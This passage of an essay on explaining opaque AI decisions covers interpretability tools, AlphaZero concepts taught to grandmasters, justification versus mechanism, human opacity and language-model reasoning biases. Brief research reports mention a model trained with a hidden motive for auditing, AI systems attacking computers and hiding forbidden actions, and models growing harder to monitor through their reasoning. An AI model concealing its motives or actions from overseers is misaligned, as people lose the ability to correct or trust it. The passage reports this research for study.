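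Anthropic also measured how much the tool helps an investigation. Researchers trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor with access to the descriptions, but not to the training data, found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. With other tools it succeeded in less than 3 per cent. The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

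Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another has some force here, because the verbalizer is as opaque as the model it describes. Reconstruction and steering provide checks that her examples lacked, but neither confirms the individual sentences in a description. A lender that sent one of these descriptions to a refused applicant might be giving reasons that played no part in the decision.

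### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

A network that outperforms people may use ideas that people do not have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without seeing human games. They then tried to teach what they found to four of the world's best players.

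AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took continuations that the program preferred and compared them with inferior ones that it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separates the two:

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, subject to *v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

Here *z*<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations at each step of a preferred continuation and *z*<sup>−</sup> for those at the same step of an inferior one. The condition requires the preferred continuation to score at least as high along *v* at every step. The inequality reverses for plans that avoid something. Minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute values in *v*, makes most entries of *v* zero, which keeps the direction simple.

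Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained this version on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the full program in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept only concepts that the network's activations on its own games could represent better than its activations on human games. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

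The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

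| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary positions, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from learning to guess what a computer would play. The test with the weaker version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and examples of a concept helped it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games.

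In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square, a natural way to develop it. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the analysis. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying it, and solved two of four afterwards.

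Other ideas were harder to teach. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where it gave space priority over winning back a pawn, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. AlphaZero was never taught rules about what matters in a position, such as bringing the king to safety early. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn such rules and find them hard to set aside.

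A direction that separates good continuations from bad ones is only part of the mechanism, and it may not affect the program's choices. The researchers tested this with strategic ideas that people had already labelled. Strengthening the direction for an idea made AlphaZero better at puzzles that required that idea, so at least some directions found this way affect its play.

Unfamiliar reasoning is also easier to check in chess than in lending or medicine. When AlphaZero plays a move that looks wrong to a grandmaster, further analysis and the results of its games can show that the move was good. A bank whose model assessed borrowers in an equally strange way would have to wait years to see who repaid, and would never find out whether the people it refused would have done so.

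### From full mechanisms to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that this aim had changed substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses more on work it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

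Lindsey argues for tracing the mechanism partly because reading what models write may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior. The team's tools include methods for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

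Monitoring requires less accuracy than explaining a decision. A monitor is useful if it flags suspicious cases for people to investigate, even if some are false alarms. But a refused applicant needs to know what produced the decision about her, and a tool that is right about most cases could still be wrong about hers.

Some researchers remain hopeful about the original goal. One obstacle has been that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping patterns. To separate the patterns, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Cirillo and colleagues point out that the list may not include the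 concept someone is looking for.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study the neurons directly. In 2023 a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary check of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the responses examined have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The essay is informal, and Cammarata says the figures depend on what counts as a single job. If they hold up, they remove one obstacle, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Feucht and colleagues could match each of their 28 neurons to a circle but could not say how Llama gets from 14 to February.

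## The case for asking for justification and not for a mechanism

Feucht and colleagues could not say how Llama turns 14 into February, but anyone can check on a calendar that February comes six months after August. Some philosophers and lawyers think that opaque decisions need this kind of check. They argue that a hospital that uses a model to decide who gets a kidney must show that its decisions are correct and defensible, but need not show how the model computed them.

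In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood so that the transfusion service will test it. His wish for a test explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for one without putting other patients at risk.

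Babic and colleagues compare the review of an AI decision to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but she reviews only the reasons in the written judgment. Likewise, a patient who is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney should be told why that place is fair. The answer might compare the patient's need, chance of surviving the operation and likely gain in years of good health with those of other patients. It might also cite a rule that holds whatever the consequences, such as that race must never count. Babic and colleagues doubt that a program can decide which values should come first, so they think people would have to write this answer.

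Some results are hard to defend no matter how the program works. Suppose the first 50 places in Tom's queue go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. The hospital can see that something is probably wrong without tracing any activations.

But a rule that race must never count is a rule about how the program decides. A program that used race could still produce a queue with an even mix of patients. To show that it had followed its rule, the hospital would have to find out what the program responds to, which it could do by changing the inputs. Similarly, suppose the Finnish lender had defended its refusal by citing the applicant's income, which it never considered. His income might have been a good reason to refuse him, but citing it would have hidden the part that his gender and mother tongue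 played. Babic and colleagues themselves accept that an appeal judge should take into account that the trial judge was bribed.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it works. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which researchers still do not fully understand. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. Understanding a system may even reduce trust. If a simple program for allocating organs marked patients down for driving a red sports car, anyone who read it would stop trusting it.

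A convincing mechanism can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died.

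*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable medical models against some writers' conclusion that it is a "lethal prejudice" to prefer them to more accurate opaque ones.

The comparison with medicines supports opaque models only if the models pass similar tests. A randomised trial shows what a drug does to patients, but a test on records held back from training, like the one the pneumonia networks passed, shows only how well a model predicts outcomes under existing care. The mistake would have been to use those networks to decide whom to send home, so a hospital should approve a model for particular uses, as regulators do with drugs. It should also compare how patients fare with and without the model, and repeat the comparison when care changes.

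### Whether people are any less opaque

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as follows:

Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

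The argument is valid, so critics such as Hill have to reject one of its premises.

Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence that people misreport their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people did not realise what had influenced them. In the best known, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. According to a summary by MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

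The experiment shows that people can be wrong about a cause of their choice, but not that they know nothing about how they chose. No single shopper could have observed the effect of position, which the researchers found only by comparing many shoppers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes the usual sceptical reading, on the grounds that it is wrong about what introspection should be able to detect.

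*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) observed that researchers cited Nisbett and Wilson constantly but that no experimental programme was continuing their work. Johansson's own experiments came close to continuing it. In one, which *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

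People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three online experiments with about 400 people in each. The experiments concerned predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, assessing job applicants from video interviews, and diagnosing disease from MRI scans. In each one, the researchers randomly assigned people to consider either a human expert or an algorithm. Some people rated their understanding of the decision process straight away, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rest first had to explain the process in detail. The average ratings were:

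| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm predicting reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People's ratings of their own understanding were about two points lower if they had to explain a human expert's decision, but only about one point lower if they had to explain an algorithm's. Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people assume that experts reason as they would themselves. In a further experiment, they told some people that it is easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend and others that it is very hard. People then rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm does this, before and after explaining the process. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38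 points among those told the task was easy, but by only 0.48 among those told it was very hard. For the algorithm, the fall did not differ significantly between the two groups.

These ratings measure how well people think they understand a decision, not how well they do. Low ratings for both judges and algorithms therefore do not show that the two are equally opaque. Recruiters also still scored 0.8 points higher than the algorithm after people had tried to explain both. Bonezzi and colleagues also suggest that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people could harm society. Young (2022) points out in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* that this argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

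Even if people and models were equally opaque, models would be easier to investigate. A lender can run the same application through a model a thousand times, changing one entry each time, but it can't make a loan officer forget an applicant and decide again. Because a lender that uses a model can find out more about its decisions, it may be reasonable to ask more of that lender.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

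Peters denies that people are always as opaque as AI systems, because giving a reason can change what a person does next. Researchers asked people to choose between pairs of faces, then switched some of the photographs so that people defended a face they had not picked. When shown the same pairs again, these people tended to choose the face they had defended. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled people about which side of a policy question they had supported. Many accepted the false answer as their own and still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

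Peters concludes that people who state a reason often commit themselves to acting on it. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience, her colleagues will criticise her if she later hires someone with even less. She may have been wrong about why she made the first decision, but the reason she gave can become the real basis for later ones.

A program that only explains another model's decisions has no such influence on them. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The explanation program gives age as the reason. That explanation will often predict the model's output correctly, but it will remain false until a programmer finds and corrects the error.

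The experiments support Peters's claim about faces and opinions, but they did not test judges or loan officers at work. Peters infers that professionals usually act consistently with their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a refused applicant normally sees only one decision, so she could not detect an inconsistency. If the loan officer becomes more consistent later, that may help future applicants, but it will not give her a true account of why she was refused.

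The people who run a model can also commit to the reasons they give for its decisions. A lender that says it refuses people for low income can test whether its model responds to income, and replace the model if it does not. Peters's argument compares one person with one AI system, so it does not rule this out. But the lender can keep this commitment only if it finds out which factors the model uses.

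### Planning a life around an opaque system

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that opacity can wrong people even when the decisions are good. He imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. It is fair and more reliable than any alternative, and rejected candidates can ask for another review. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, study abroad or keep her post in the student union. She also cannot weigh the job against other things she wants, such as starting a family or learning the sitar.

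Asking for more transparency on these grounds is not a double standard, because a secretive human panel would leave the student in the same position. If judges and recruiters are as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues believe, Vaassen's argument gives people a reason to ask them for more transparency too.

Vaassen thinks the student needs to know which changes in the inputs reliably change the result, for example, that candidates without a degree almost never succeed. She can ignore a pattern that gives a tiny advantage to a small group of applicants with a certain kind of Twitter name. A full account of the mechanism would not help her much, because she could do nothing with a list of the nodes that her answers activated.

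A supporter of justification could answer that the government need only publish the qualities that make a good civil servant, so that students can develop them. This would be enough if GOV-1 responded directly to those qualities. But suppose it gives higher scores to people who have studied abroad, only because good candidates have often done so. A student who stayed at home and got better at the work might not improve her chances. If the government published this pattern instead, students might go abroad just to raise their scores. Vaassen's concern is therefore also a reason to choose a model that responds to what the job requires, even if another predicts slightly better.

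### Explaining how and why the model was built

Selbst and Barocas also want decisions to be justified, but they doubt that people can judge a rule by whether it seems sensible. They discuss a well-known image model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. Wolves often live in snowy places, which seems to explain the mistake, but Selbst and Barocas suspected that the opposite story would have sounded just as convincing.

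Intuition helps even less when a rule is merely strange. One company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. The pattern might reflect something about their character or be a coincidence, and one cannot tell which from the rule alone.

Selbst and Barocas therefore propose that developers document the goals and constraints they started with, how these shaped the model, and how people use its output. For example, a lender that wants to avoid losses might train a model to predict default, while one that wants to make the most money might train it to predict profit. A lender that wants to reach people other lenders overlook might collect different data.

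Lenders can also use the same prediction differently. One might automatically refuse anyone with more than a 50 per cent risk of default, while a credit union might ask a loan officer to review everyone between 40 and 60 per cent. A predatory lender could use the prediction to find people in poorly served areas who would accept very high interest rates. One can condemn that practice without knowing how the model works.

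Developers could publish this information in an algorithmic impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that American law has required since 1970. They would describe the options they considered, why they rejected some, and what effects they expected. The public could comment on a draft. Alternatively, developers could keep the records private until they had to produce them for a lawsuit or an audit.

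Such a statement would have been useful in the Finnish case, because somebody chose to include gender and mother tongue in the score and would have had to say why. It would have helped less with the pneumonia networks. Nobody had decided that asthma should lower a patient's risk, so a record of the researchers' decisions would not have included it. Even with good documentation, people still have to test a model to find out what it learned.

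### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a justification that does not depend on the mechanism. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and has important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. It is the claim that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of exactly 1/2.

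The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on November 25.

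Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results by a permitted rule. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The check does not depend on whether a person or a network wrote the step, or on how they arrived at it. A proof that passes is therefore valid, and because mathematicians accept the axioms, they can also accept its conclusion as true.

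People still have to check that the kernel works and that the proof uses no unusual axioms. They also have to read the formal statement and its definitions to make sure that Lean has proved the Riemann hypothesis and not something that only resembles it. But they don't have to read the 17 million lines or know what happened inside Claude.

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than certainty. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, and the proof caused a long controversy. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that people wanted to understand why the result was true, and that few had doubted it. Unlike a certificate from Lean, a proof that people understand can also give them ideas for other problems.

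The shorter version of the Riemann proof should make it easier to look for such ideas. At one line per second and eight hours a day, someone would need about 590 days to read the original but less than three days for the shorter one. Understanding it would take much longer, but people can study the argument without reconstructing how Claude found it.

No program can check a loan decision or a diagnosis in this way. Lean could prove that a lender's software refuses everyone who scores below 40, but not that 40 is a fair threshold or that people below it are likely to default. Those two claims depend on values and facts about the world, which no agreed set of axioms contains.

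The evidence can also arrive too late, as when a doctor has to start treatment before a biopsy confirms the diagnosis. Even a known outcome may not settle whether a prediction was right. If a model correctly gives each of 100 borrowers a 20 per cent risk of default, about 80 of them will repay, and their repayments do not show that the model was wrong. A lender has to judge its model mainly by what happened to other customers, whereas Lean can check the exact theorem a mathematician wants to prove.

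## Whether language models judge causes and logic as people do

The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a step in a proof by its form, whatever the step is about. People find it hard to judge arguments this way and tend to approve of those whose conclusions they already believe. Psychologists have found that people also make systematic mistakes about causes. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have learned the same biases. Researchers have tested this by giving models the kinds of puzzles that psychologists use to study people.

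### Two causes of one effect

Suppose a borrower misses a payment. We now have more reason to suspect that he lost his job and more reason to suspect that he had a large car repair bill, since either could have caused it. If we then learn that he did have a large repair bill, we have less reason to think he lost his job, because the bill already accounts for the missed payment. Psychologists use the term "explaining away" for this drop in the probability of one cause when we learn of another.

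The size of the drop depends on how strong the causes are and how often people miss payments for other reasons. A common way to calculate it uses the noisy-OR formula:

P(*E* = 1 | *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*C*<sub>1</sub></sup>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*C*<sub>2</sub></sup>

*E* is 1 if he missed the payment, *C*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if he lost his job, and *C*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if his car needed repairs. Each *m* is the strength of a cause, meaning the probability that it would produce the effect by itself. The leak, *b*, is the probability that some other cause, such as a forgotten date, makes him miss the payment. The formula multiplies the probabilities that each of these causes fails to produce the effect, then subtracts the result from 1.

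Take a leak of 0.1 and strengths of 0.8, and suppose that each cause is present half the time, independently of the other.

| Lost his job | Car repairs | Probability of a missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 |
| No | Yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 |

The four rows are equally common, so we can compare them directly. If he missed the payment and his car was fine, the probability that he lost his job is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1), or 0.89. If he missed the payment and his car needed repairs, it is 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82), or 0.54. The difference, 0.35, is the amount of explaining away.

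Before we know whether he paid, the probability that he lost his job is 0.5 whether or not he had a repair bill. People tend to explain away too little, and to treat one cause as a sign of the other even when they know nothing about the effect.

### Models and students on the same questions

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 undergraduates at New York University, whose answers came from an experiment published in 2017. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) had compared only four models with the same students. Each of the 11 tasks in the 2026 study involved two causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society. A typical task stated which causes or effects were present and asked for the probability of another, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked at patterns across the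 answers because no single number was correct, as the instructions did not give the strengths of the causes or how common they were.

The models' answers resembled the students' in some ways. Both gave the effect a higher probability when more of its causes were present, and both ranked the tasks similarly by probability. The closest-matching models had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

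But *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reported that 24 of 30 models explained away more strongly than the students, whose probability for the first cause fell by only about 0.1 when the second was present. In all, 27 models explained away to some degree. (Some of the 30 were versions of GPT-5 with different settings.) Most models also treated the two causes as independent until they had information about the effect, while the students did not.

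The researchers then fitted the noisy-OR formula to each model's answers to find the leak and strengths that best reproduced them. The average strength minus the leak measures how much a model or person relies on the stated causes alone. In the example above, it is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. Most models scored higher than the students. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1, so they answered almost as if each stated cause always produced the effect and nothing else ever did. A few models scored lower than the students when they had to answer immediately.

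A larger leak could explain part of the students' behaviour. With a leak of 0.4 and strengths of 0.5, the probability that the borrower lost his job is 0.64 if his car was fine and 0.55 if it needed repairs. The difference of 0.09 is about what the students showed. Weak explaining away can therefore be a sound calculation by someone who thinks that people miss payments for many reasons. But a larger leak doesn't explain why the students failed to keep the causes independent, because the formula leaves the probability of job loss at 0.5, whatever the leak, until we know whether he paid. Either the students were mistaken or they suspected something that the instructions had ruled out, such as a flood that damaged both the car and the workplace.

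Dettki and colleagues also tested how easily the models' judgments could be disturbed. In some versions they replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings, so knowledge of economics or weather would not help. In others they inserted irrelevant text, either filler Latin or sentences from a different story. When irrelevant text was added, many models explained away less, and more of them treated one cause as evidence about the other.

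Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, mostly restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight combinations of conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied a great deal when it answered immediately and much less when it reasoned first, and its rank correlation with the students rose from about 0.34 to 0.85. However, Dettki found that chain of thought slightly weakened explaining away in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already good at it.

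Dettki and colleagues write that even when the models were given irrelevant text, they treated the independent causes as related less often than people did. But the students never saw the irrelevant text, so we don't know how much it would have affected their answers. The models are also old, since the newest in these comparisons, GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 family, came out in 2025.

### Causal caution in practical advice

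The puzzles stated what caused what. People who ask for advice often have only a correlation, and a careful adviser has to notice that the causal information is missing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested whether four language models remained cautious about inferring causes when the same statistical relationships appeared in academic questions and in requests for practical advice.

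The four models showed caution in 91.7 to 100 per cent of responses to the academic questions and in 6.7 to 18.3 per cent of responses to the requests for advice. Among prompts that led to a recommendation for action, 1 response out of 200 showed caution. The researchers then asked the models to reconsider their judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships", without saying what a good answer would contain, and the rates rose to between 71.4 and 100 per cent.

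The models could evidently apply the rule, but they seldom did so when asked for advice. Such a model might explain in an exam answer why moving house need not cause defaults, then advise a lender as if moving did cause them. A model that follows rules more closely than students do in a puzzle with a stated causal structure may therefore not reason carefully about causes elsewhere. The researchers report no comparison with humans, and many human consultants might do no better.

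### Valid arguments with false conclusions

A valid argument can have a false conclusion and an invalid one a true conclusion, so there are four combinations. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
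| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The arguments about roses and mice have the same form, but the one about roses is easier to accept because people already know that roses are flowers. In 1983, the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues showed this content effect in people, who often judged an invalid argument valid when its conclusion was plausible.

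Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for content effects in ten models of up to 32 billion adjustable numbers. They built 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The set covered all 64 possible combinations of premises, with true conclusions in half of the arguments and false ones in the other half. The researchers measured the content effect as:

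CE = ½[(*A*<sub>valid, plausible</sub> − *A*<sub>valid, implausible</sub>) + (*A*<sub>invalid, implausible</sub> − *A*<sub>invalid, plausible</sub>)]

*A* is the model's accuracy on each kind of argument. The effect is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if the model's answers follow plausibility alone. A model that called every argument invalid would also get 0, because it would be wrong about every valid argument and right about every invalid one, regardless of plausibility. The measure therefore separates the effect of plausibility from a general tendency to answer "invalid".

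These were the results for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba when they had to answer immediately:

| Accuracy on arguments that are | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with a plausible conclusion | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid, with an implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, with an implausible conclusion | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Invalid, with a plausible conclusion | 67.5% | 90.8% |

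For Qwen2.5-32B, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, so the content effect, which is their average, is 34.8 points. For Qwen3-14B it is 21.3 points. Qwen3-14B rarely accepted an invalid argument because its conclusion was true, but it rejected nearly two in five valid arguments whose conclusions were false.

Both models did much better when they reasoned in writing first. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, and accuracy rose to about 95 and 97 per cent respectively. Both models are also old, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B in 2024 and Qwen3-14B in 2025.

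The models erred in the same direction as people do, but no students took this test, so it does not show whether the models erred as often.

### How validity and plausibility overlap inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the confusion in the models' activations. They recorded the activations just before a model answered, then subtracted the average for arguments it called invalid from the average for arguments it called valid:

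*v*<sub>validity</sub> = μ<sub>valid</sub> − μ<sub>invalid</sub>

The result is a direction in the model's activation space from "invalid" to "valid". In a separate task, the researchers asked the model whether single statements such as "some dogs are cats" were true, and calculated a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way.

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For validity and plausibility, it was between 0.48 and 0.64. For validity and two other distinctions, whether a request is harmful and whether one category includes another, it was between −0.17 and 0.13. The overlap between validity and plausibility is therefore not just something that any two yes-or-no questions share.

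In a steering test, the researchers added the *plausibility* direction to a model's activations when it was about to call an argument invalid, and subtracted it when the model was about to call one valid. At some of the later layers, this reversed a large share of the model's answers about validity. Pushing the activations along the validity direction also changed the model's answers about whether statements were true.

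Part of this result follows from the overlap. If two directions are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding one also adds 60 per cent of the other. The test shows that the overlap is large enough to change the model's answers, but not that a believable conclusion normally moves the activations in that way when nobody intervenes.

Two other findings make that more likely. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared 57 combinations of model and prompt, and found larger content effects where the two directions were more alike. They also tried to separate the two judgments by adding to a model's activations the difference between its average activations in the validity task and in the truth task. At a well-chosen layer, with the difference multiplied by 1.5, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, without retraining or written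 reasoning.

It is not yet known why the directions overlap. The researchers suspect that the training text is the cause, because most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises. Text with few valid arguments for false conclusions gives a model little training in distinguishing validity from truth. If so, the overlap is a kind of shortcut, since plausibility does predict validity in ordinary writing.

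### Newer models and a competition

Stronger models show less of this bias. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when they conflicted. The gap was 0.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap, at 46.9 points.

The figure for the small model probably has little to do with belief. The model called most arguments invalid, so it recognised only 16 per cent of the valid ones. In this set, 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A program that answered "invalid" every time would therefore show a gap of 52 points. The small gaps for the Gemini models are more informative, because those models got more than 98 per cent right on both kinds of argument.

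The organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition held early in 2026, asked for systems that could judge validity regardless of content. One of their examples runs: not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. There were four subtasks, two of them in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Systems received a score that combined accuracy with the content effect, here in percentage points:

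score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The competition's measure of the content effect is broader than the Bertolazzi study's because it also includes any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025. By itself, the model got 98.43 per cent of the English arguments right, with a content effect of 2.13. The researchers also used the model only to rewrite each argument in a standard form, with letters in place of words such as "cats" and "animals", and let a fixed set of rules decide whether that form was valid. This system got every answer right. In the multilingual version, the model by itself got 96.87 per cent right.

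Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, showed that the model's content effect of 2.13, which cut its score to 45.74 out of 100, may be due to chance rather than bias. The English test had only 191 arguments, about 48 of each of four kinds. A model that made its few errors at random would rarely spread them evenly over the four kinds, so it would still seem to have a content effect. They calculated that an unbiased model with 98 per cent accuracy should show an effect of about 2.3 by chance. When they compared the competition entries with simulated unbiased models, only four entries had a content effect that chance could not readily explain.

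We can learn little about language models by themselves from most of the entries' results, because many teams let a logic program make the final decision. Kartáč and colleagues found that their system depended on the logic program. When their small model, Qwen3 4B, judged the arguments by itself, it had an accuracy of 84 per cent and a content effect of 14.67. When it only translated them into logical notation for a theorem prover, accuracy rose to 96 per cent and the content effect fell to 2.28.

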